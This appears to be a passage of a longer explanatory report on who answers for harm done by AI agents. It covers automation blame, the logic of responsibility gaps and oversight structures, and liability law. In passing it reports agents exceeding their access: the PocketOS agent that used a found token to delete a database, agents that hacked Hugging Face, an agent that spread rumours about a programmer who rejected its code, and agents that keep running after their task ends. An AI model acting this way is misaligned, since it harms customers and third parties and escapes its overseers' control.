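Elish includes one case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and it had clearly not done what its designers intended. She therefore expects operators to become crumple zones when a dramatic accident attracts immediate publicity, the operator can see that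 something is wrong, and the automation has technically performed as designed.

Crane avoided much of the blame for the deletion at PocketOS. He told his side quickly, headlines named the agent, and he never had a chance to refuse the command. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's requests a day is in a worse position. If one of those requests destroys a database, an approval system working as designed will log the employee's name beside the command, even if the screen never showed what the command would do.

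### Answering for a decision someone else made

A person can also have to answer for an AI's decisions in everyday work, even when there has been no accident. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in healthcare, finance and management. For each system, the researchers asked who had the authority to decide and who had to justify the decision or bear its consequences. They found that the AI had three different roles.

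| AI's role | Who decides | What the worker answers for | Example | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | The worker's own decision | AI flags a possible bleed on a scan, radiologist makes the diagnosis | Signs that the AI may be unreliable in this case |
| Arbiter | The AI | The AI's decision, to a customer | AI refuses a loan, banker tells the applicant | Reasons and next steps to pass on |
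| Manager | The AI, by default | Any departure from the AI's instruction | AI assigns stations to a restaurant crew | A way to question patterns over time |

The gap between authority and accountability is widest in the arbiter role. One banker said of refused applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system had approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologize to the one it refused. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had misjudged these customers, but it gave them little opportunity to add the missing context.

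In Bovens's terms, the customer is a forum that can ask questions, but the banker answering them does not know the reasons for the decision. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an accountability-authority asymmetry. It can harm the banker even when a refusal was correct, because the banker still has to explain it. It also harms the customer, who cannot correct a mistake without learning what it was.

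When the AI acts as a manager, workers mainly have to justify disagreeing with it. A recruiting director said that once a recommendation appears, departing from it "feels like the decision that needs defending". Someone in this position may follow advice they believe is wrong.

Suppose a recruiter thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong and her own choice is right. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she expects 20 points of blame, because everyone follows the AI. If she overrules it and she is wrong, she expects 100. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points if she follows the AI and 0.4 × 100 = 40 points if she overrules it, so she minimizes blame by following a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong. With these invented numbers, she would need to be more than 83 percent sure that the AI was wrong (100 ÷ 120) before overruling it would lower her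 expected blame.

This is another reason people defer too much to AI, besides trust and fatigue. A company cannot fix it by telling the recruiter to use her own judgement if it still asks her for an explanation only when she disagrees with the AI. It could ask for an explanation whether she agrees or disagrees, or review a sample of decisions in which she followed the AI.

The sixteen interviews reveal these arrangements but are too few to estimate how common they are. Each role also came mainly from one field, so some of what the bankers described may be specific to banking. They would face angry applicants even if a distant credit committee, rather than a computer, had refused the loan. The interviews are also older than their publication date suggests, because a 2024 paper used the same sessions. The systems mostly scored, flagged or scheduled things, whereas a present-day agent could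 produce a fluent explanation for the banker to pass on. That explanation would help the customer only if it gave the actual reason for the refusal.

### Blame, control and the duty to answer

People asking who is to blame often confuse three questions: whom others blame, who had control over the outcome, and who should have to answer for it. An applicant who is refused a loan may blame the banker they met. The bank had control, because it chose the software and decided whether staff could overrule it, and the supplier had some control over how the software scored people. The bank should answer for the refusal, through someone who can find out the reason and reopen the case. The banker could be that person only if the bank gave her those powers.

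Companies can exploit confusion about who is to blame. Tech Policy Press argues that institutions choose whichever account places a decision outside their control. They may say that the system acted on its own, or that a person in the loop made the decision.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a dispute over the American health insurer UnitedHealth in which the second account is central. Families of patients who had died sued the company in 2023, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had systematically denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew 90 percent of its denials were errors. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

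If UnitedHealth is right, the algorithm was an assistant and the reviewers had control. If the families are right, it was an arbiter, and the reviewers were there to put a human name to its decisions. A reviewer's signature is compatible with both accounts. Better evidence would be how often reviewers departed from the tool, what information they had besides its output, and what happened to those who disagreed with it. (What the law makes of such cases comes later.)

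People do seem to care about control when they have information about it. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors judged whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it, and then divided the fault. When these answers made one party look more responsible than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84 percent of second-round comparisons. The participants in the lending experiments had no such information and tended to blame the human. Much misplaced blame may therefore come from not knowing who could have prevented the harm, and a company that wants to protect its bankers can start by telling refused applicants who made the decision and who can change it.

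## Which decision structures leave exactly one party responsible?

When a company decides who must approve what, and in which order, it also decides who will be able to prevent an error. Logicians have worked out which of these arrangements always leave exactly one party responsible. In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov argues that designing such arrangements should be its own field, because the procedures people use for joint decisions are still primitive.

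Most of this work uses one strict test. A party is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the events that led to it, the party had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The test is one reading of the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969 and gave counterexamples to. There is a responsibility gap if no party meets the test, and formal diffusion if two or more do. Formal diffusion concerns only what the parties could have done, not whether each felt less obliged to act.

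### One rule, two opposite faults

Suppose an engineer and an AI reviewer must both approve a new version of a program before it goes live, and they decide at the same time. They both approve, and the release turns out to be bad. Both are responsible because either could have stopped it by refusing, so this is a case of formal diffusion.

Suppose the company applies the same rule to stopping an agent that is damaging its files. Neither the engineer nor the reviewer can guarantee a stop, because the other might refuse. If the agent keeps running, nobody is responsible, even if neither tried to stop it.

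When an action needs two keys, either keyholder can block it but neither can guarantee it. The rule therefore produces formal diffusion when the action is harmful and a gap when failing to act is harmful. In Jiang and Naumov's example of diffusion, fish die only if two factories both pollute a river, so both factories are responsible. In their example of a gap, a prisoner is spared execution only if a clemency board and a governor both support him, so neither is responsible if he is executed.

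Voting in order can shrink a responsibility gap. If the reviewer votes first to stop the agent, the engineer can guarantee the stop, so she alone is responsible if she refuses. If the reviewer votes against stopping, the engineer cannot stop the agent, and the reviewer could not have guaranteed a stop either. Three combinations of votes leave the agent running. All three fall in the gap when the parties vote at once, but only two do when they vote in order. Order does not help with a bad release, because each party can still refuse it.

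| Rule | Responsible for a bad release | Responsible if a harmful agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree, voting at once | Both | Nobody |
| Both must agree, reviewer votes first | Both | Engineer if the reviewer voted to stop, otherwise nobody |
| Either can act alone, voting at once | Nobody | Both |
| Engineer decides alone | Engineer | Engineer |

### Someone has to settle it alone

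Only the last rule in the table leaves exactly one party responsible in both cases. Two theorems explain why this is hard to do any other way. Both use the concept of an elected dictatorship, a procedure in which, on every possible path, some party reaches a point where it alone can choose any outcome. For example, a manager might assign each release to either the engineer or the reviewer, who then decides alone.

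For decisions with two possible outcomes, Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem assumes that everyone knows all the earlier choices, though several parties may choose at once, and it requires a responsible party for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

A party that could have settled the outcome either way is responsible, because it could have brought about the opposite of whatever happened.

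For the other half, suppose that at the start nobody can guarantee whichever outcome they choose, but the engineer can guarantee a release. Nobody else can guarantee a block, because the two guarantees would contradict each other. If the engineer carries out her plan, there is at least one path on which she never gains the power to block the release. Otherwise, she could have guaranteed a block from the start by waiting for that power and using it. On that path the release goes ahead and nobody could ever have prevented it, which is a gap. A procedure without gaps must therefore begin either with a sole decider or with nobody able to guarantee anything. If nobody can, the same argument applies at the next step, and so on until a decider appears.

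The theorem fails when there are three options. Suppose the engineer can cancel a release or pass it to the reviewer, who either publishes it now or delays it. The engineer could have avoided a cancellation by passing the release on, and either of the other two results by cancelling. There is therefore no responsibility gap, even though neither party could choose among all three options.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) considers parties who act one at a time and know all earlier choices, with any number of options. It proves that a procedure that never makes two parties responsible must be an elected dictatorship. With only two parties, one must be a dictator from the start, able to force any outcome.

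The two-party case follows quickly from the general theorem. The decision can be treated as a game won by the first party able to settle the outcome alone. By the theorem, someone always wins, so the game cannot end in a draw. In a finite two-player game without draws, one player has a winning strategy from the start. That player can always reach sole control and then choose any outcome, so it was in control all along. If one person and one AI agent take turns, and the company never wants both to be responsible, it has to give one of them full control.

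However, full control does not guarantee sole responsibility. Suppose the engineer submits a release, the reviewer can object, and the engineer can override the objection. The engineer has full control, but if the reviewer objects to a sound release and the engineer drops it, both are responsible for losing it, because the reviewer could have let it through. Naumov and Tao make the same point about American legislation. Congress can override a president's veto, but if it doesn't, the president and Congress are both responsible for the bill's failure. To leave the engineer solely responsible, the company would have to make the reviewer's opinion purely advisory.

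Naumov and Tao note that a secret majority vote among three or more parties avoids formal diffusion of responsibility without a dictator. But it does so by leaving nobody responsible for the result, since no single voter can guarantee anything. Chockler and Halpern's graded measure would still give each member of the majority some responsibility.

### When only bad outcomes count

Because investigators rarely ask who was responsible for a release that went well, Jiang and Naumov require a responsible party only for bad outcomes. They consider parties who each act once, in a fixed order. Under these conditions, the two-key rule for releases has no gap even though neither party can force a release through, so the theorem about gaps no longer holds. Jiang and Naumov report that structures free of both faults exist "in abundance".

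Their example is a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume, and a woman and a man must appear at the opening ceremony in the same colour or the team is disqualified. If all three choose at once, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and then Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a disqualification. If Bob and Charles choose before Ann, neither can guarantee a match, but she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a disqualification.

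But Ann is still a sole decider. Bob and Charles wear at most two of the three colours, so she can choose to match or to clash. Any structure in this setting that avoids both gaps and formal diffusion has such a decider, as long as a bad outcome is possible. On a given path, the first party able to guarantee a good outcome must settle the result with its choice. Otherwise, a later party might also gain the power to prevent a bad outcome and fail to use it, and the two would share responsibility. Without a sole decider, a company that counts only bad outcomes can avoid either gaps or formal diffusion, but not both.

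Jiang and Naumov also studied how hard it is to check a structure whose rule is written as a logical formula. If 30 parties each choose yes or no, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, which is more than a billion. To rule out gaps, a checker must show that *for every* bad combination, *some* party had a choice that would have prevented a bad outcome *for all* later choices. Problems with this pattern belong to a class called Π₃. Ruling out formal diffusion belongs to Π₂, which has one fewer switch between "every" and "some". Ruling out both gaps and formal diffusion also belongs to Π₂, because a structure with neither fault has the simple form just described.

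All three problems are among the hardest in their complexity class, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A computer can still handle a rule with five parties by trying all 32 combinations. A company with hundreds of agents would do better to build in a known decider from the start than to rely on a checker to find one later.

### Is the test too strict?

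If the engineer and the reviewer both ignore a runaway agent, it seems odd to excuse each because the other's help was needed. Jiang and Naumov mention another test, "seeing to it", under which a party is responsible if its action guaranteed the harm. Refusing to turn a key guarantees that the agent keeps running, so both would be responsible under this test, which is a more natural answer. But Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, found that for some outcomes nobody is responsible under either test.

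Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* uses conditions closer to everyday judgement. To be responsible, a person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, must have been a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and must have had an alternative that was less likely to make them a cause. An engineer who ignores the runaway agent meets all three conditions, because voting to stop it would have kept her from being a cause.

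Gaps, which Braham and van Hees call responsibility voids, can still arise. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had a better choice available.

Braham and van Hees prove that, with at least three possible outcomes, a procedure must have a dictator if it never fragments responsibility and never leaves a void, where no one is responsible for the outcome. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair chooses Ben. Ben and Alice both work in social choice theory, so the member who voted for Alice is responsible only for hiring someone in that field, and Charlie's supporter only for hiring a man. Braham and van Hees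 would rather accept fragmentation than a dictator or a void, since fragmentation often reflects people's different roles. But it makes blame harder to compare, because someone has to decide which feature mattered more.

Responsibility voids can also depend on how a team combines its votes. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses Philip Pettit's case of a committee at an employee-owned firm deciding whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The same problem could arise if three reviewers vote separately on whether a release is secure, fast and private. If each reviewer finds a different fault, every criterion passes by two votes to one and the release goes ahead, although all three reviewers would have blocked it.

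Pettit argues that nobody is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have prevented the result by voting strategically, against their own view on some questions. Strategic voting is a poor remedy for AI reviewers, because a company wants each one to report honestly on every criterion. The company can avoid the problem by also asking the reviewers to vote on the release as a whole.

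### Responsibility for the gap itself

When no party is responsible for an outcome, some party may still be responsible for the fact that no one is. Shi introduced this idea, and Jiang and Naumov develop it in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025). A party is second-order responsible if it could have guaranteed that any harm would have a responsible party, but did not.

If the reviewer votes first in the two-key stop and votes against stopping the agent, it leaves a responsibility gap. Had it voted to stop, either the agent would have stopped or the engineer would have been responsible, so the reviewer is second-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to someone, that person is responsible; otherwise, the chair is second-order responsible. The same reasoning would apply to a manager at the lender who never decided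 whether Carla should forward the supplier's release notes.

If the chair falls ill and nobody has arranged a replacement, there is a second-order gap, for which someone may be responsible at the third order. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* parties each act once in order, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower. They prefer this to holding a whole group responsible for failing to coordinate, since a group's members can blame one another. But the guarantee is weak in a large team, because a party that is tenth-order responsible may have been so far from the harm that few people would blame it much.

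### A decider who cannot answer

The theorems treat people and AI agents alike, so a company could meet their conditions by giving the AI reviewer the final say. The AI would then be the only party responsible for every bad release, but it could not compensate anyone. It might not even be responsible under Braham and van Hees's conditions, which require moral agency. A structure that the logicians would call gap-free can therefore still have the kind of gap Matthias described.

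Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for an AI agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. If these are different companies, two parties again share responsibility. Under the test, two parties also share responsibility if the analysis starts earlier. A company that could have kept the decision for its engineer could have prevented the bad release, so it shares responsibility with the reviewer. The number of responsible parties therefore depends partly on how far back the investigator starts.

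Under this test, people who choose the decider badly also escape responsibility. A manager who assigns each release to either the engineer or the reviewer can never guarantee a good result, because either might decide wrongly. He is therefore never counterfactually responsible, even if he sends the riskiest releases to a reviewer he knows is unreliable.

A human decider may not know enough to decide well. Suppose the engineer alone decides whether to install a security patch, and she cannot tell whether it is sound or faulty. Refusing a sound patch leaves customers exposed to attack, and installing a faulty one breaks their systems. If either harm occurs, her other choice would have prevented it, so she is responsible under a test that ignores what she knew.

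Under a fairer test, a strategy counts only if it works in every situation she cannot distinguish from the real one. Neither installing nor refusing the patch works in all of them, so she is not responsible. Nobody else had any control, so no one is responsible, even though she had the final say.

Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps also covers decisions made with imperfect information, where being an elected dictatorship is no longer the exact condition for avoiding gaps. They define two versions, epistemic and semi-epistemic, that also account for what the decider knows. Every epistemic elected dictatorship is gap-free, and every gap-free procedure is a semi-epistemic elected dictatorship, but neither class matches the gap-free procedures exactly. In the patch example, the company could close the gap without changing who decides, by showing the engineer a test result that reveals whether the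 patch is sound.

The test can be unfair even when it takes account of knowledge. If refusing an ordinary release does no harm, the engineer can prevent every bad release by refusing all of them. She knows this strategy would work, so under the test she is responsible even for a defect that nobody could have found. The test leaves out what is lost by never releasing anything, whereas Braham and van Hees say that a person's alternative must also be reasonable.

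### What a second key is worth

A two-key rule for releases is meant to stop any one party from putting out a bad one. A company that replaces the rule with a sole decider knows who was responsible, but loses protection against that person's mistakes or dishonesty. An advisory reviewer can keep much of the benefit of a second check if the engineer listens to it, but it cannot stop an engineer who means to do harm. Braham and van Hees add that a group with a dictator loses the benefit of its other members' knowledge.

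In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. A structure has "*k*-oversight" if at least *k* parties are responsible for every harmful outcome, so each could have prevented it. They compare this with separation of duty in information security, where different users must carry out the crucial steps of a process. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and three-oversight against two that collude.

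In one of their examples, six factories surround three lakes. Each factory borders two lakes and dumps one load of pollutant into one of them. Four factories border each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump there. One AI agent chooses for the first three factories and another for the remaining three, so each agent controls two of the factories on every lake. Either agent can save all the fish by sending one load to each lake, because the other can add at most two loads to any lake. Both agents are therefore responsible if any lake's fish die.

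Mohsen and Naumov prove that if a company can achieve *k*-oversight by redistributing control over the decisions, it can do so with only *k* agents. They also give an algorithm that finds such an arrangement or shows that none exists. Its running time grows moderately with the size of the decision diagram, but each additional yes-or-no choice can double that size.

Two-oversight guarantees that two parties can prevent a harm, but it does not guarantee that either will notice it. Like any second check, the second party's oversight is most useful when that party has different information from the first and a reason to intervene.

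The company in the two-key example could require both approvals for a release but let either party stop a running agent. Each bad outcome would then have two responsible parties. However, the engineer or the reviewer could halt useful work without the other's consent. That may matter little if the work can resume later, but a lot if the agent is running a hospital's systems.

Mohsen and Naumov suggest that more serious harms may warrant a higher *k*. A routine change that a team can reverse in a minute may need only one decider, while deleting live data deserves more protection. At PocketOS, a 48-hour delay on deletions would have let Crane undo the agent's command. He would have become another responsible party if he had let the delay run out, but he would more likely have saved the bookings.

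## Who is liable in law?

A court can hold several parties liable for the same harm, and someone who has lost money mostly cares whether at least one of them can pay. An injured person who sues (the claimant) has four main ways to establish liability, although the details differ between countries.

| Route | Whom it reaches in a mixed team | What the claimant must show | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
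| Negligence | Any person or company that was careless | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused | Courts seldom compensate strangers for purely financial loss |
| Liability for others | The employer, or another principal | A wrong by someone acting on its behalf | An AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong |
| Product liability | The maker, and sometimes the importer or seller | A defect, and harm that the defect caused | Mostly limited to injury and damaged property |
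| Contract | The company that made the promise | A binding promise, a breach and a loss | Terms that cap or exclude compensation |

Many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for these rules to work. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) attributes this view to "technological exceptionalism". Courts have handled cases fairly well where one company clearly ran the system, but they have less experience with a chain of suppliers like the one behind the deletion at PocketOS.

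### Carelessness

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract.

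Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a loss. The airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

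Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have a stronger defence.

Misleading a customer is also one of the few kinds of carelessness for which courts readily compensate a purely financial loss. The rental firms that lost their bookings when PocketOS's database was lost would have a harder time suing Railway or Anysphere in negligence, because they had no direct dealings with either company and suffered no physical injury. They might argue that lost data is damaged property, but courts are divided on whether it is.

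A court decides whether someone was careless by comparing their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) favour such objective standards because current AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depended on intention might leave nobody liable for using them. Evidence of over-deference is also useful under this standard. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and a company that knows this will find it harder to argue that a long series of approval prompts amounted to reasonable care.

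### Acting on someone's behalf

An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If Ana negligently approves a loan, the person harmed can sue the lender without showing that its managers did anything wrong.

This rule does not extend neatly to an AI agent. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, instead treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. If the lender's AI agent makes an error that no employee could reasonably have caught, no employee has committed a wrong for which the lender is liable. The claimant would have to show that the lender itself was careless, for example in choosing the software.

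The law firm Jones Walker summarises a proposal by Gervais and Nay, who call AI agents "phantom agents" because they affect people's legal rights but cannot bear responsibility. Courts already attribute human knowledge and intent to corporations, which have no minds, so attributing an AI agent's conduct to the company that uses it would be a modest step.

A software supplier can sometimes count as a legal agent of its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the agent of employers who delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling established only that such a claim is possible.

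### Defective products

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The claimants argued that Autopilot's design was defective and Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator.

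In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33 percent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Together, those sums are a third of the total, which was about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

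The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), business groups have asked the appeals court to reject what they see as a new duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the verdict shows how a jury may divide fault but is not yet a dependable precedent.

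The case also involves a car, which is plainly a product. American courts have not settled whether software supplied by itself counts as a product.

### What the contract promised

A rental firm that sued PocketOS for breach of contract would have to show what PocketOS had promised about access or backups, that the service fell short, and what the firm lost as a result. It would not have to explain how an agent found a token. PocketOS could then sue its own suppliers under its contracts with them. But software suppliers often cap their liability at a set number of months' fees, so PocketOS might have to pay far more than it could recover.

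When a program makes a deal, a court may have to decide whose knowledge determines whether the deal is binding. In 2017, B2C2's trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the Singapore exchange Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer who had written the software. He had not known that anyone was trading by mistake, so the trades were binding and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. However, that software followed fixed rules, and a programmer is less able to predict what a language model will agree to.

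What the lender knew could also decide any claim it brought against the supplier whose update stopped the tax comparison. Courts usually treat what an employee learns on the job as known to the company. Since Carla received the release note, the lender could hardly argue that nobody had told it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the systems, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

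These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

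The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. They must now take measures to support this understanding, but they do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

Even once the oversight duties apply, they will leave large gaps. Coding agents are not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not have covered the one at PocketOS. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The breach may still help to prove negligence under national law. A company might also assign oversight to someone who approves nearly everything. The requirement that overseers have authority could prove more useful than the requirement that they be trained, since a banker who can only pass on a system's refusals clearly lacks authority.

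The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

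The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida court. Suppose a defective machine and a careless operator together injure a bystander, who loses €100,000, and the maker is 33 percent at fault. If each party pays only its own share, as in the Tesla case, the bystander can collect €33,000 from the maker and has to pursue the operator for the other €67,000. Under the directive, the bystander can collect the full €100,000 from the maker without pursuing the operator, and the maker must try to recover the operator's share itself.

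But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property, or the loss of data that they did not use for work. A rental firm cannot claim for lost bookings, and a person cannot claim for being unfairly refused a loan.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A refused loan applicant must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules of fault, along with its laws on discrimination and data protection.

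### California closes one way out

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Labour unions supported the bill that created this rule, AB 316, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

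The rule removes one excuse but does not make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence or another wrong, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. Companies therefore cannot shift fault to a machine, which cannot pay damages, but they can still shift it to each other. In a dispute like the one over PocketOS, Anysphere could not blame the agent's independence, but it could blame Railway's interface and PocketOS's token.

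Foreseeability is central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' hack of Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a wrong that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

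Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a court must first establish which AI caused the harm. They point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge. But California does not need to identify one agent among hundreds, because OpenAI ran them all. Identifying the agent matters far more when copies working for several companies could have caused the same harm.

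### Sorting agents like dogs

Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School would sort AI agents much as the law has long sorted animals. In *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), a Harvard Gazette interview, he describes a scheme he developed with his colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. It rates an agent by how dangerous it is and by its "domesticity", or how closely it is tied to someone who controls it and can answer for it.

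| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian, such as Air Canada's chatbot | Fox, such as an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull, such as a military AI system | Wolf, such as an agent that empties a crypto wallet |

Weinstock would have different rules for AI agents with an identifiable owner and those without one. A person harmed by an agent without an identifiable owner may have nobody to sue, like someone bitten by a wolf rather than a pet dog. A bank's website could turn away any agent without a digital "collar" that identifies its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

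One of his models is the Charter of the Forest, first issued in England in 1217. Where its rule on dogs applied, an owner near a royal forest had to either have three claws cut from the dog's forefoot, so that it could not chase the king's deer, or pay three shillings. The owner therefore had a duty to make the animal safer before it did any harm.

Modern English law has a similar division. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a wolf, is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. The keeper of an ordinary dog is generally liable only if they knew of the trait that made it dangerous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting this Act to AI agents, but warns that a user could hardly know that an agent was dangerous if it misbehaved only rarely and at random. Treating every agent as a dangerous species would remove that difficulty,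 but would make an office worker liable for accidents that nobody could have predicted.

The weak point of the Harvard scheme is its category of ownerless agents. Unlike a wild animal, every AI agent was built and started by someone, and someone usually pays for the computers it runs on. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) observes that owners answer for harm done by their animals and nobody answers for harm done by feral ones. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a company could escape liability by losing track of its agents. The 1971 Act avoids this because the last keeper of a lost or abandoned animal remains its keeper until someone else takes over. That rule would suit agents that keep running after their task has ended, which Weinstock compares to stray dogs. It would be harder to apply to the chains he expects, in which thousands of agents instruct one another and nobody can trace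 an action back to a person.

An agent can also change category within seconds, as the one at PocketOS did when it found the token. A rule based on how dangerous an agent is would have to cover what the agent can get access to as well as what its owner meant it to do.

Weinstock also suggests that AI agents may one day need a form of legal personhood so that people can sue them. Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, because nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. If an AI agent had no such person behind it, nobody could make it answer to a court.

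### Making the provider pay

Others would place more liability on the companies that make AI agents. The think tank interface draws an analogy with British legislation on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer or software developer when the vehicle drives itself. It argues that a person without effective control should not bear the fault, so it proposes levels of autonomy to help courts and insurers decide how far responsibility should move.

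*Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who expect companies to design safer agents if they have to pay for the harm the agents cause. They rely on product liability and on unjust enrichment, under which a court can take away profits a company made unfairly at other people's expense. A provider also sees failures across thousands of customers and can correct them all at once, whereas each customer may see only one.

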